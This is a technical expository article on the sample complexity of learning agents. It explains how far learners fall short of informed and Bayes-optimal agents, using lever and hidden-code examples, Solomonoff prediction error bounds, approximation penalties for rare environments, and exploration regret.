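# Sample complexity of learning agents and their distance from ideal rational agents

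## Ideal agents, learning agents and the distance between them

The sample complexity of a learning agent is the amount of experience it needs before it performs nearly as well as possible. The term comes from statistical learning theory, where it means the number of labelled examples a program needs before it can classify new ones accurately. In *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade (2003) asked how much experience a program needs in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn to act from rewards. Kakade considered this question harder than the one about classification because the setting is more realistic. In one version, the agent must follow a single unbroken chain of experience, with no simulator for trying things out first.

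To judge whether an agent acts "nearly as well as possible", theorists compare it with an ideal rational agent, a mathematical construction that extracts everything relevant from each observation and never makes a mistake in reasoning. Real learners extract less, so they need more observations to act equally well. The difference may be only one of timing, with an inefficient learner behaving as the ideal agent would, but later. That depends on which ideal agent is meant and on conditions that usually go unstated.

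### Environment, policy and value

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes the setting in a very general form. In each cycle, an agent outputs an action, and an environment then returns an observation and a numerical reward. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with, such as a maze, a market or a person at a keyboard. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history of actions and observations. A policy in this sense already includes learning, because a program that improves with practice follows the same policy throughout, and only the history it responds to grows.

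Many results concern a narrower case, the Markov decision process, in which the environment's response depends only on its current state and the latest action.

The value of a policy is the total future reward an agent can expect from following it in a particular environment. Hutter adds up rewards over a finite lifetime. If the agent runs forever, the sum could be infinite, so the usual solution is to discount later rewards by multiplying a reward n steps ahead by γⁿ, where γ is slightly below 1. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025), a paper on exploration, defines value this way. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and an agent that earns one point at every step has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

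### The informed agent and the Bayes-optimal agent

The informed agent knows the true environment from the start, so it has nothing to learn and acts optimally. If the environment contains dice, it knows the odds but cannot predict the rolls.

The Bayes-optimal agent is uncertain about its environment. It begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each environment it considers possible, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation. It follows the policy with the highest expected reward under these probabilities. Hutter's AIXI is an agent of this kind whose prior covers all computable environments. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey of the field, explains that such an agent values an action both for the reward it brings and for the information it provides, because information leads to more reward later.

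A small example shows how the two ideals differ. Suppose an agent has ten pulls on two levers. Lever A always pays half a point. Lever B is either good and always pays one point, or bad and never pays, and the agent's prior probability that B is good is 0.4. The informed agent pulls B ten times if B is good and A ten times if it is bad, which earns 10 or 5 points, or 7 on average. The Bayes-optimal agent pulls B first. That pull has an expected payoff of 0.4 points, less than A's 0.5, but it reveals which lever is better for the other nine. This agent averages 6.7 points. An agent that always chooses the lever with the higher expected immediate payoff never pulls B and earns 5.

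That last agent falls 2 points short of the informed agent, and the shortfall has two parts:

informed − learner = (informed − Bayes-optimal) + (Bayes-optimal − learner)

Here the 2 splits into 0.3 and 1.7. The 0.3 is due to ignorance, and no agent starting from the same prior could avoid it on average. The 1.7 is avoidable inefficiency. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) states this split as an identity for any policy and any prior. The identity is trivial as algebra, but it is informative because neither part can be negative when averaged over the prior.

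In a single environment the avoidable part can be negative. If lever B is the bad one, the agent that never pulls it earns 5 points and the Bayes-optimal agent earns only 4.5. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an outline of a research programme on the mathematics of agency, argues that an agent lives in one world, and that good average performance over many possible worlds does not by itself explain good performance in that one.

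The expected loss from not knowing the environment also depends on the prior, and people who distrust any particular prior often prefer to look at the worst case. For a finite set of environments with a known reward function and a fixed horizon, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this expected loss under the worst possible prior equals the smallest worst-case loss that any policy can guarantee. In the lever example, the worst prior gives the good version of B a probability of 1/11, and the expected loss is about 0.45 points. An agent that tries B first with probability 10/11, and otherwise stays with A, never loses more than that in expectation.

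"Avoidable" here means that the observations contained enough information to do better, whether or not any machine could have done so. The Bayes-optimal agent has to plan over every combination of a state and a belief it might come to hold, which Ma and Lee describe as typically intractable. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* distinguishes optimal actions from feasible behaviours, which are those that some program can produce on a computer of finite speed and size. Some of what the split classifies as inefficiency may therefore be impossible for any feasible program to avoid.

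### Regret, sample complexity and what they leave out

Regret is the total reward a learner loses compared with the informed agent. Low regret in one environment is weak evidence of learning. As *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) observes, a program that happens to start with the optimal policy for that environment has zero regret and learns nothing. Researchers therefore judge a learning algorithm by its average or worst-case regret over a family of environments.

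Ma and Lee define regret and sample complexity in terms of the same gap. At each step, they take the difference between the best expected future reward available from the current state and the expected future reward of the learner's present policy. Regret is the sum of these gaps, and sample complexity is the number of steps on which the gap exceeds a chosen tolerance, epsilon. A policy whose gap is within the tolerance is epsilon-optimal.

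A learner can have low regret but high sample complexity, or the reverse. Suppose epsilon is 0.1. One learner falls short by 1 on each of its first 100 steps, another falls short by 0.2 on each of its first 300, and both are perfect afterwards. The first has higher regret (100 against 60) but lower sample complexity (100 against 300). A learner that falls short by 0.05 on every step has a sample complexity of zero, but its regret grows without limit.

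Definitions vary between fields. Ma and Lee measure the gap from whatever state the learner has reached. A learner already in a trap, a state from which it can never recover optimal performance, may therefore add nothing more to either count, even though its lost reward keeps growing relative to an informed agent that avoided the trap. For pure prediction, which involves no choice of actions, *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning* (2022) defines sample complexity as the length of the shortest run over which the average error is epsilon or less. Early mistakes raise that average, and their effect shrinks as later successes accumulate.

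One learner is more sample-efficient than another if it needs less experience to reach the same level of performance.

*Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qian, Storkey and He, 2026) compares each action that a trained agent takes in deployment with the action that maximises the true value, and adds up the losses. This total measures final performance, and it can be equally low for an agent trained on a thousand episodes or a billion. It also does not account for what the agent had reason to believe. A Bayes-optimal agent that tries lever B and finds it bad has acted rationally given its beliefs, yet it incurs a loss on that pull. Qian and colleagues chose this approach because, they argue, the training of modern systems is too vast and opaque for anyone to reconstruct an agent's beliefs, while its behaviour can be observed.

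A shortage of computing time is different from a shortage of data. Standard Bayesian decision theory assumes an agent that already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, as *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) points out. But an agent betting on a very distant digit of π lacks the time to compute it. More data would not help, because the definition of π already fixes the digit.

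### A hidden code of ten bits

This example is small enough to calculate completely. A code consists of ten bits, and all 1,024 codes are equally likely. At each step, the learner receives a question and its true answer. The question is whether the code has an odd or even number of 1s in a random subset of the ten positions, where each position is included independently with probability 1/2. If the code is 1011001110 and the subset contains positions 1, 3 and 4, the answer is "odd". The learner does not choose the questions, so the example separates learning from exploration.

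One learner combines all the answers it has received. Each answer is a linear equation in the ten unknown bits, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Some answers are redundant because they follow from earlier ones, as the parity of positions 1 and 3 follows from the parity of positions 1 and 2 and that of positions 2 and 3. Each non-redundant answer rules out exactly half of the codes that still fit, so ten of them leave a single code.

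Getting all ten useful answers takes about 11.6 questions on average, which is the sum of the average waits for each one. When 2ᵏ codes still fit, a fraction 1/2ᵏ of all possible questions is redundant, so the average wait for a useful one is 2ᵏ/(2ᵏ − 1) questions. The first useful answer therefore takes 1024/1023 questions on average, the ninth takes 4/3, and the tenth takes 2.

The surplus over ten hardly depends on the length of the code. For n bits, the total is n plus the sum of 1/(2ᵏ − 1) for k from 1 to n, and that sum never exceeds about 1.607, the Erdős–Borwein constant (*On the binary digits of the Erdős-Borwein constant*, 2026). Bad luck also adds few questions. *Secure and Private Cloud Storage Systems with Random Linear Fountain Codes* (Karimzadeh Kiskani and Sadjadpour, 2017) uses the same mathematics for retrieving files from a network of servers, and its bound implies that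 15 questions settle a ten-bit code with a probability of at least 95%.

Another learner picks one of the 1,024 codes at random and keeps it until an answer contradicts it. Then it picks again from all 1,024, with no memory of earlier answers or guesses. Any wrong code disagrees with the true one on exactly half of all possible questions, so ruling out a wrong guess takes two questions on average. The learner makes an average of 1,023 wrong guesses before it picks the right code, so it needs 2 × 1,023 = 2,046 questions on average. It needs about 6,130 questions to have a 95% chance of holding the right code.

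Psychologists once seriously considered this procedure as a theory of how people learn. Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues (2014), in *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample*, trace it to Restle's 1962 model of concept learning, which assumed that people remember neither the data nor the hypotheses they have tried. Later experiments showed that people do use such information and that the model describes them poorly. Bonawitz and colleagues propose a variant that also keeps one guess until the evidence counts against it, but then draws the next guess in proportion to its probability given all the evidence so far. They prove that, across many such learners, the share holding each hypothesis matches its Bayesian probability.

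The variant finds the right code after 10 questions on average. While 2ᵏ codes still fit, its guess is wrong with probability 1 − 1/2ᵏ, and that stage lasts an average of 1/(1 − 1/2ᵏ) questions. The product is 1, so each of the ten stages adds exactly one wrong guess on average. The total is slightly lower than 11.6 because a learner can guess the right code before it has enough evidence to be sure. Forgetting accounts for almost all of the difference between 10 and 2,046.

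Suppose an examiner awards one point for every step on which the learner's current code is right, starting before the first question, and keeps the score secret so that the learner gets no information from it. No policy can beat one that always names a code fitting all the answers so far, so the combining learner is Bayes-optimal here.

| | Informed agent | Combines all answers | Guesses and forgets |
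|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong steps | 0 | 10 | 2,046 |
| Average questions until it can be certain | 0 | 11.6 | never certain |
| Value with γ = 0.99 | 100 | 90.5 | 4.7 |
| Final performance | always right | always right | always right |

Over a long run without discounting, the forgetful learner's regret of 2,046 points consists of 10 points for ignorance and 2,036 for inefficiency. With discounting, the forgetful learner collects under 5% of the available value, even though both learners end at the same answer and stay there, because most of its success comes too late to count for much. The gap between the learners also grows quickly with the size of the problem. A twenty-bit code takes the combining learner about 21.6 questions and the forgetful learner 2,097,150.

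The forgetful learner's one advantage is that it stores only ten bits and checks one parity per question. The combining learner has to store and solve up to ten equations, which still takes little computation. A third method, which writes out all 1,024 codes and crosses off those that fail, needs the same 11.6 questions but much more computation, so methods with the same sample complexity can differ greatly in computing time. Solving the equations is easy only if the answers are truthful, and occasional false ones make the problem far harder to compute.

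### The claim that an inefficient learner is only late

The forgetful learner looks like a clear example of an inefficient learner that behaves as the ideal agent would, only later. There are reasonable grounds for expecting the same of other inefficient learners. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* defines learning which hypothesis is true as converging to the behaviour that is optimal if that hypothesis is true. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that simple learning procedures may look irrational step by step and still lead to a rational solution in the long run.

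The code, however, meets several conditions that other problems may not. One is that the learner and the ideal agent have the same goal. A learner scored only on the first five bits would have no reason to get the other five right, however many questions it saw.

A learner also needs enough data. After 100 questions the forgetful learner has about a 5% chance of holding the right code, so anyone who stopped the run there would most likely find it holding the wrong one. An agent that acts can also cut off its own supply of data. The agent that never touches lever B does this, and more time would not help it.

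The true code is among the hypotheses the learner considers, a condition called realizability. If instead the code begins with 1 and both learners consider only codes beginning with 0, the forgetful learner redraws forever, and the combining learner soon finds that no code fits. The range of available policies can be too narrow in a similar way. *Beyond Markovian* (2025) analyses a search for one rewarded leaf at the end of a branching tree, where lack of memory lowers the return a policy can achieve. The best policy that looks only at its current position has an expected return of 1/2ᵀ, where T is the depth of the tree, while a policy that remembers which leaves it has found empty and avoids them achieves 1.

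Finally, the learner can recover from mistakes. A wrong guess only loses it a point, whereas a lock that jammed permanently after one wrong entry would be a trap.

Whether the claim is true can depend on the choice of ideal. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) notes that Bayes-optimal agents do not in general become optimal in the limit of unlimited time. The lever example suggests why. If the prior gives the good version of B less than one chance in eleven, the Bayes-optimal agent never pulls B and so never finds out whether it is good. A learner that ends up doing the same matches the Bayes-optimal agent, but it will never match the informed agent if B is in fact good.

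Even when all the conditions hold, the claim can be true of a learner's score but not of its conduct. The combining learner has an even chance of being right when two codes are left, which takes 9.6 questions on average, and both codes fit every answer so far. The forgetful learner takes about 1,420 questions to reach an even chance. If it is wrong at that point, its code typically contradicts around half of the answers it has received, and an ideal agent would never hold such a code. Even after both learners have found the right code, only the combining learner can be certain of it, because the forgetful learner has kept no record that would justify a large bet on its code.

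## How fast a perfect Bayesian predictor learns, and what approximation costs

A pure predictor observes a sequence one symbol at a time and, before each one, assigns a probability to every symbol that could come next. Its predictions don't affect the sequence, so it never has to explore and cannot fall into a trap. Theorists can therefore calculate how much an ideal learner loses through ignorance and how much more a learner may lose by being slightly worse than ideal. That extra loss is very small on average but can be very large in an unusual environment.

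For a predictor, an environment is a probability distribution over sequences. It may be deterministic, like the digits of π, or random, like the tosses of a biased coin. The informed predictor gives every symbol its true probability.

### The Bayesian mixture and its error bound

The Bayes-optimal predictor starts with a list of possible environments ν₁, ν₂ and so on, each with a prior weight. The probability it gives to a string x is the weighted average

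ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + …

This average is the Bayesian mixture. To find the probability of the next symbol, the predictor divides the mixture probability of the past followed by that symbol by the mixture probability of the past alone. This has the same effect as updating with Bayes' rule, so an environment that gave the past a low probability loses influence over the next prediction.

The standard measure of performance is total squared error. The error at each step is the sum, over all possible symbols, of the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities. The total adds these errors over all steps and averages over the sequences that the true environment, μ, might produce. If μ has prior weight w, the total for the Bayesian mixture never exceeds ln(1/w), however long the sequence. Hutter writes out the central step of the short proof in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff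 Prediction*, and Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) give a compact version in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*.

The argument begins with a property called dominance. The mixture is a sum of nonnegative terms, one of which is w·μ(x), so ξ(x) ≥ w·μ(x) for every string x. The mixture therefore gives every string at least w times the probability that the informed predictor gives it.

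Dividing and taking logarithms gives log₂(μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ log₂(1/w) for every string x. The average of the left-hand side over the strings that μ produces is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of ξ from μ, so the divergence is also at most log₂(1/w) bits. The divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to store the data with a code designed for ξ instead of μ.

By the chain rule, the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each conditional on the ones before. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the divergence for the whole string is the sum of the expected divergences at the individual steps. That sum is therefore at most log₂(1/w) bits, however long the string is.

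The squared error at each step is at most ln 2 times the divergence at that step in bits. The total squared error is therefore at most ln 2 × log₂(1/w), which equals ln(1/w).

In the ten-bit code example from the previous section, the 1,024 codes are equally likely, so the mixture's total log loss is at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Before a non-redundant question, the mixture gives "odd" and "even" a probability of 1/2 each, so its log loss is one bit. Redundant questions add no loss, because the mixture already gives the correct answer probability 1. The ten non-redundant questions therefore bring the total to 10 bits, which equals the bound. Each also adds (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2 to the squared error, for a total of 5, which is below the bound of ln 1,024 ≈ 6.9.

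The ideal predictor learns fast because the bound on its total squared error depends on the logarithm of the prior weight. With a million equally likely environments the total is at most 13.8, and doubling their number raises the bound by only 0.7. The bound also limits sample complexity, since for the million environments it implies that the expected number of steps with squared error above 0.01 is at most about 1,400.

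It does not show when those steps occur. Chernov and colleagues note that, for a very broad class of environments, no useful guarantee is possible for any particular time step. For example, if a sequence has a million 0s followed by 1s forever, even an ideal predictor that favours simple patterns will be almost certain of another 0 when the first 1 arrives, and so will make a large error after a million observations.

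In a random environment even the informed predictor makes mistakes, so the useful measure is how many more the Bayesian predictor makes. Hutter considers predictors that guess each bit by sampling from their own probabilities. If the informed predictor makes E mistakes on average, the Bayesian one makes fewer than H + √(2EH) more, where H is the KL divergence in natural units and is at most ln(1/w). With a prior weight w of one in a million and 10,000 mistakes by the informed predictor, the Bayesian one makes fewer than about 540 extra mistakes. The gap between their error rates shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows.

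### Kolmogorov complexity and the Solomonoff prior

The bound holds only if the true environment has a positive prior weight, so the cautious choice is a prior that covers very many environments. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed one that covers every environment a computer program can generate and gives more weight to the simpler ones.

Kolmogorov complexity makes "simpler" precise. The complexity K of a string or an environment is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it on a fixed universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A string of a million 0s has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A typical record of a million coin tosses has a complexity of about a million bits because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it.

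The Solomonoff prior gives each string x the probability that such a machine's output begins with x when its program is a series of random coin tosses. A particular program of length l comes up with probability 1/2ˡ, so short programs get most of the weight. Up to a constant factor, this prior is a Bayesian mixture over all computable environments, with weight 1/2ᴷ on an environment of complexity K. With that weight, the general bound limits the total squared error to about K × ln 2. For an environment of complexity 20, whose prior weight is about one in a million, the limit is about 14.

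For deterministic binary sequences, the number of wrong predictions is also of order K. Chernov and colleagues explain that no predictor could do better in general, because each binary symbol provides at most one bit of information about the environment, and predictions can't be reliable until the observations have provided all K bits.

The bound can still be far higher than the actual number of errors. One example is a sequence in which every symbol is the same image, 512 by 512 pixels with 24 bits of colour per pixel. If the image has no pattern, its complexity is about 6.3 million bits, and the standard bound allows millions of errors. The ideal predictor makes only a few, because the first copy reveals the whole image. Chernov and colleagues, who give this example, prove a sharper bound on future errors, based on how much information about the environment is still missing from past observations.

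This predictor needs little data, but no computer can run it. Calculating the prior exactly would require the output of every program, including programs that run forever without printing anything more, and no general method can identify all of those. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) treats Solomonoff's predictor as a gold standard for practical methods to approximate. The error bound gives no guarantee for an agent such as AIXI, whose actions determine what it observes.

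The error bound also depends on the choice of universal machine. One machine can imitate another by running a translation program of some length c, so switching machines changes any environment's complexity by at most c bits and adds at most c × ln 2 to the bound. This difference is negligible over a long sequence, but the choice of machine can determine the predictions in a short one, because someone can always design a machine on which a favourite hypothesis has a very short program.

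### Training a network to imitate the ideal

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains how a neural network can learn to approximate a Bayesian mixture without performing an explicit Bayesian calculation. The training procedure picks a task at random, generates a sequence from it, and adjusts the network to reduce its log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability the network gave to each symbol that came next. The procedure then repeats this with new tasks, without identifying the task to the network.

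The network's training sequences come from a mixture of all the tasks, weighted by how often each occurs. For any predictor ρ, the expected log loss equals the entropy of the mixture, which no predictor can reduce, plus the KL divergence of ρ from the mixture. The divergence is zero only when ρ equals the mixture, so the best possible network makes the same predictions as the Bayesian. Each task's prior weight is its share of the training data. After training, the network's weights stay fixed, and it adapts to a new sequence through its memory of the sequence so far, which is a form of in-context learning.

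Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with coins of unknown bias. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, the Bayesian probability that the next toss is heads, after h heads in t tosses, is (h + 1)/(t + 2), so seven heads in ten tosses give 2/3. They trained a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from each toss to the next, on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses. Its memory states formed a grid much like the one a Bayesian would need to count heads and tails. The order of tosses doesn't affect the Bayesian prediction, and the network reached nearly the same state after heads then tails as after tails then heads.

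In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the Solomonoff prior. They generated random programs in a language with only seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks on the outputs. Limiting the running time and program length makes the prior computable, and the limited version approaches the true one as the limits rise. Training used 64 million sequences of up to 256 symbols.

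Grau-Moya and colleagues could not compare their networks trained on program outputs with Solomonoff's predictor, which nobody can compute, so they also trained networks on sources with a known exact solution. In these sources, the next bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. The largest Transformer, a network of the type behind current language models, matched the exact Bayesian predictor on sequences of the training length. The Transformers failed on sequences four times as long, although the exact method works at any length. The networks trained on program outputs beat a loose benchmark and transferred some of what they had learned to other tasks, but the researchers say they cannot guarantee that these networks share the universality of Solomonoff's predictor. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) continues this work and finds that training on the output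 of random computations, before anyone has chosen a task, can benefit later learning.

Good prediction alone does not show that a network has learned Solomonoff's prior. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that any competent predictor exploits visible statistical regularities, so a low log loss is compatible with many ways of weighting hypotheses. In *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) report that leading language models systematically violate a condition that any Bayesian predictor must meet when the order of the data is irrelevant. They regard these violations as a sign of the gap between real networks and the theoretical optimum. The theory describes only a network at that optimum, so it does not establish how much a network loses by stopping slightly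 short of it.

### Where a small average error can hide

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) answers that question for a network whose expected log loss is within η bits of the minimum. Equivalently, its KL divergence from the mixture is at most η. This bounds the total excess loss over the whole sequence, however long. Networks come close to η = 0.01 in small experiments. In work by Genewein and colleagues, the loss of networks trained on coins whose bias changes at unknown moments differed from that of the exact Bayesian method by about 0.01 nats (0.014 bits) over 256 tosses.

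For an environment with prior weight w, Li and Teng prove that the network's total squared error is at most about

1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

The first term is essentially the ideal predictor's bound. The second comes from approximation, and it grows with 1/w rather than with the logarithm of 1/w. If the complexity is 20, the prior weight is exactly 1/2²⁰, and a network is on average 0.01 bits worse than the ideal predictor, then the first term is 20 and the second is 0.01 × 1,048,576, or about 10,500. The network may therefore have hundreds of times the ideal predictor's error in this environment.

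Training weights every mistake by how often it occurs. Suppose one training document in a million uses a rare notation, and the network's loss on each such document is 10,000 bits higher than it needs to be. This raises the average loss by 10,000 divided by a million, or 0.01 bits per document, which is too little to notice.

Li and Teng construct a predictor that is this bad. They take a deterministic environment and an opening stretch of its sequence to which the mixture assigns a very small probability q. Their predictor copies the mixture everywhere except on the next N symbols of the sequence, where it gives 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each.

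Under the mixture, the predictor reaches each altered prediction with probability at most q, and each adds at most one bit of divergence. The total expected divergence is at most qN bits, so the predictor stays within its allowance if N is η/q, rounded down. In the chosen environment, however, the rare opening always occurs, so the predictor makes all N altered predictions, and each adds 1/2 to its squared error. With q = 1/2²⁰ and η = 0.01, it predicts 50/50 for 10,485 steps and accumulates an extra error of about 5,240.

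It remains to find environments in which q is as small as the prior weight, up to a constant factor. Li and Teng use sequences made of m 1s, a 0, m bits that no short program can produce, and then 0s forever. Such bits exist because there are more m-bit strings than programs shorter than m bits. The opening 1s encode the length of the irregular part, which stops longer patterns from sharing the same opening and raising its probability. Such an environment exists for every m, so the penalty of order η × 2ᴷ occurs in infinitely many environments.

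In this extreme example, the sequence consists only of 0s after its irregular opening, but the altered predictor keeps treating each bit as a coin toss through thousands of them. A real network would probably do better, because it would have learned from more common sequences that long runs of 0s tend to continue. The theorem shows which errors are possible when training loss is low, but not where a network's errors remain after training by gradient descent, the usual method.

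Li and Teng prove that the extra squared error, averaged over environments in proportion to their prior weights, is at most 0.693 × η, or about 0.007 in the example. The rare environment's error of 5,240 is consistent with this bound because, with a prior weight of one in 1,048,576, it adds only 0.005 to the average.

The mixture's prediction is the average of the environments' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities. The proof combines this with an identity about averages: the average squared distance from a set of points to any other point equals their average squared distance to their own mean, plus the squared distance from that mean to the other point. Applying the identity at every step splits the error exactly into the ideal predictor's unavoidable error and the error due to approximation, much like the split between ignorance and inefficiency in the lever example.

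The same split can mislead when applied to a single environment. Genewein and colleagues write a network's loss in an environment as the sum of the environment's own randomness, the ideal predictor's regret and the network's divergence from the ideal. This sum is exact on average over the prior. For a single environment, the last term must be averaged over the sequences that environment produces, and the network may be much further from the ideal on those sequences than on typical ones.

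### When the test differs from the training data

Most practical questions lie between the average over all environments and the worst single one. A user may care about a group of tasks that were uncommon in training. Li and Teng cover such cases with a number C, chosen so that no environment is more than C times as likely in the test as it was in training. The average extra error, compared with a Bayesian predictor that knows the test distribution, is then at most

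0.693 × (√(log₂ C) + √(Cη))²

With η = 0.01, the bound gives these values:

| What the test contains | C | Bound on the extra error |
|---|---|---|
| The same mix as in training | 1 | 0.007 |
| A family that made up 1% of training | 100 | 8.9 |
| A family that made up 0.1% of training | 1,000 | 28 |
| One environment with weight 1/2²⁰ | 1,048,576 | 7,900 |

The last row is for the same environment as before, with a slightly tighter limit than the general formula gives. The coin-tossing predictor reaches 5,240 if q equals the prior weight, so the true worst case in that example lies between 5,240 and this limit.

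The bound for a family of tasks depends on the family's total share of the training data. If a family makes up 0.1% of the data, its average error is at most 28, even if each task in it makes up only one millionth of the data. The error on an individual task can still be much higher than the family's average.

A developer could protect a rare task by making it 1% of the training data. Under the formula, this lowers the task's bound from 7,900 to 8.9 and raises the bound for the original tasks only from 0.007 to 0.034. These figures assume that the network approximates the new mixture as closely as the old one, though the new mixture may be harder to learn. Li and Teng apply the same reasoning to fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a particular task. Mixing in some of the original data limits how much the model loses on its earlier tasks.

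Approximation also makes the choice of universal machine matter more. For the ideal predictor, a difference of up to ten bits between two machines adds at most about 7 to the error bound. For an approximate predictor trained with one machine's prior and tested with the other's, C can be as large as 4¹⁰, or about a million. The bound on its average extra error is then 7,900, the same as for the single rare environment.

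Li and Teng suggest two ways of changing the training. The first is to label each training sequence with its category, so that the developer can measure and limit the excess loss in each category separately. The average extra error within a category then no longer depends on how rare the category is, and the network does not need the labels after training. The second is to minimise the average of the squared loss on whole sequences, so that a few very bad sequences count for more. If the network gets equally close to the new optimum, the penalty term then grows with √(η/w), which is about 100 in the example instead of 10,500. However, the new optimum is not the Bayesian mixture, and the bound gains a term that grows slowly with sequence length.

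### Learning from finitely many sequences

So far η has described how close the network is to the mixture, regardless of how it was trained. A real network learns from a finite sample. Li and Teng divide its shortfall into a representation error, because the best network of the given design may not match the mixture, and an optimisation error, because training may not find that best network. The chance that the KL divergence exceeds the sum of these errors by any fixed margin falls exponentially with the number of training sequences.

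The expected divergence can nevertheless be infinite. Suppose the true source is a fair coin and the learner chooses between two hypotheses, one that the result is always 0 and one that it is 1 a quarter of the time. If all m training tosses are 0, the learner chooses "always 0". It then gives probability zero to a 1, which comes up half the time, so its log loss is infinite. The chance of such a sample is 1/2ᵐ, under one in a million for twenty tosses, but any positive chance of an infinite loss makes the expected loss infinite.

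Squared error avoids this problem because it cannot exceed 2 at any step. Using it, Li and Teng show that the expected average extra error is at most the representation error plus the optimisation error plus a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of training sequences.

In Li and Teng's proof, the exponential rate depends on the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence, so the guarantee is weak when some sequences are very rare. If all sequences of twenty bits are possible, the rarest has a probability of at most one in a million, and the guarantee becomes informative only after more than a trillion training sequences. Real networks may need far fewer, but the theorem does not prove that they do. It also covers only test sequences of the same length as the training sequences, and Li and Teng leave longer ones as an open problem.

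### Whether approximation only delays

If the total shortfall η is finite over an unlimited sequence, an approximate predictor's total error is also finite in every environment with a positive prior weight. Its predictions therefore converge to the true probabilities, as the ideal predictor's do, but they take longer to get there.

However, the delay can be far longer than the ideal's learning time. The ideal's total error grows in proportion to the complexity of the environment, while the worst-case penalty doubles with every additional bit of complexity. The forgetful learner's waiting time grew in the same way with the length of the code. Cutting η a thousandfold, from 0.01 to 0.00001 bits, offsets only about ten bits of complexity.

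The coin-tossing predictor takes 10,485 steps after the rare opening to match the ideal predictor again, so it never does if the sequence ends 1,000 steps after that opening.

The assumption that the network's total shortfall is finite is also strong. Suppose the network instead falls short of the mixture by a small constant amount, such as 0.001 bits per symbol. Li and Teng's construction then works without any time limit. Once the sequence has passed an opening to which the mixture gives a probability below 0.001, the network can treat every later symbol as a coin toss, because this adds no more than 0.001 bits per symbol to its average loss. Such a network has an excellent average loss but never learns the environment.

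Before the learner's predictions approach the ideal predictor's, it may also behave in ways the ideal never does. A predictor that tosses coins at least resembles an ideal one that has not yet seen enough data. But the same allowance of 0.01 bits would also let the learner give the correct symbol a probability of only 1/16 for about 2,600 steps, since each such prediction loses at most four bits. During those steps it would be confidently wrong about a sequence that the ideal predictor might already have learned to predict.

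The evidence on how often trained networks behave like this is so far indirect. Li and Teng cite earlier work on distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. That work found that average performance can improve while performance on under-represented groups gets worse, a pattern their theorems allow. Grau-Moya and colleagues found that their networks had higher loss on sequences from longer programs, which are also rarer. This result is inconclusive because the ideal predictor's error bound also rises with complexity, and they could not compute the ideal predictor's exact loss to subtract it from the networks' loss.

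## How long an agent that must act stays short of optimal

A predictor observes the next symbol whatever it guessed, but an agent that acts observes only the consequences of the actions it takes. Kakade points out several ways this makes learning harder than learning from labelled examples. The environment supplies no ready-made training set, because the agent's own behaviour determines what it observes. The agent's goal is a high long-term reward, but it observes only the immediate one. Training and testing also aren't sharply separated, so time spent improving a policy is often time not spent using it.

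The agent therefore has to explore, which means taking actions that look worse than the best one it knows. Even the Bayes-optimal agent gave up some expected immediate reward when it tried lever B. How much more a practical learner gives up depends on how it explores and on how much trying one action teaches it about the others.

### Counting the steps on which an agent falls short

Kakade, like Ma and Lee, defines sample complexity as the number of mistakes, meaning steps on which the learner falls short of optimal by more than ε. A bound on this number must hold with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small allowed probability of failure. Kakade's bounds do not depend on the length of the run.

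Ma and Lee evaluate the learner's current policy as if it would never change, whereas Kakade evaluates the algorithm, including the learning it has yet to do. Under Kakade's definition, an agent that is about to spend twenty steps on an experiment that lowers its reward already falls short of optimal, even if its best guess at a policy is perfect.

This count and regret can rank two learners differently, as an earlier example showed, and the difference can become extreme over an unlimited run. Suppose one lever gives a point with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, each pull is a separate episode, and ε is 0.1. A committing learner pulls each lever 65 times, then pulls only the one that gave more points. About 99% of the time, it chooses the better lever and makes only 65 mistakes in total. In the remaining 1% of cases, it loses an average of 0.2 points per pull forever. Its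 average regret over a million pulls is therefore about 2,000 points and grows in proportion to the number of pulls.

A checking learner pulls the lever with the better record, except on square-numbered pulls (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on), when it pulls the other one. Over a million pulls, it loses about 200 points to its 1,000 checks and a little more early on, when the worse lever may still have the better record. Its expected regret grows only with the square root of the number of pulls. But it never stops checking, and each check of the worse lever falls short of optimal by more than ε, so it makes infinitely many mistakes.

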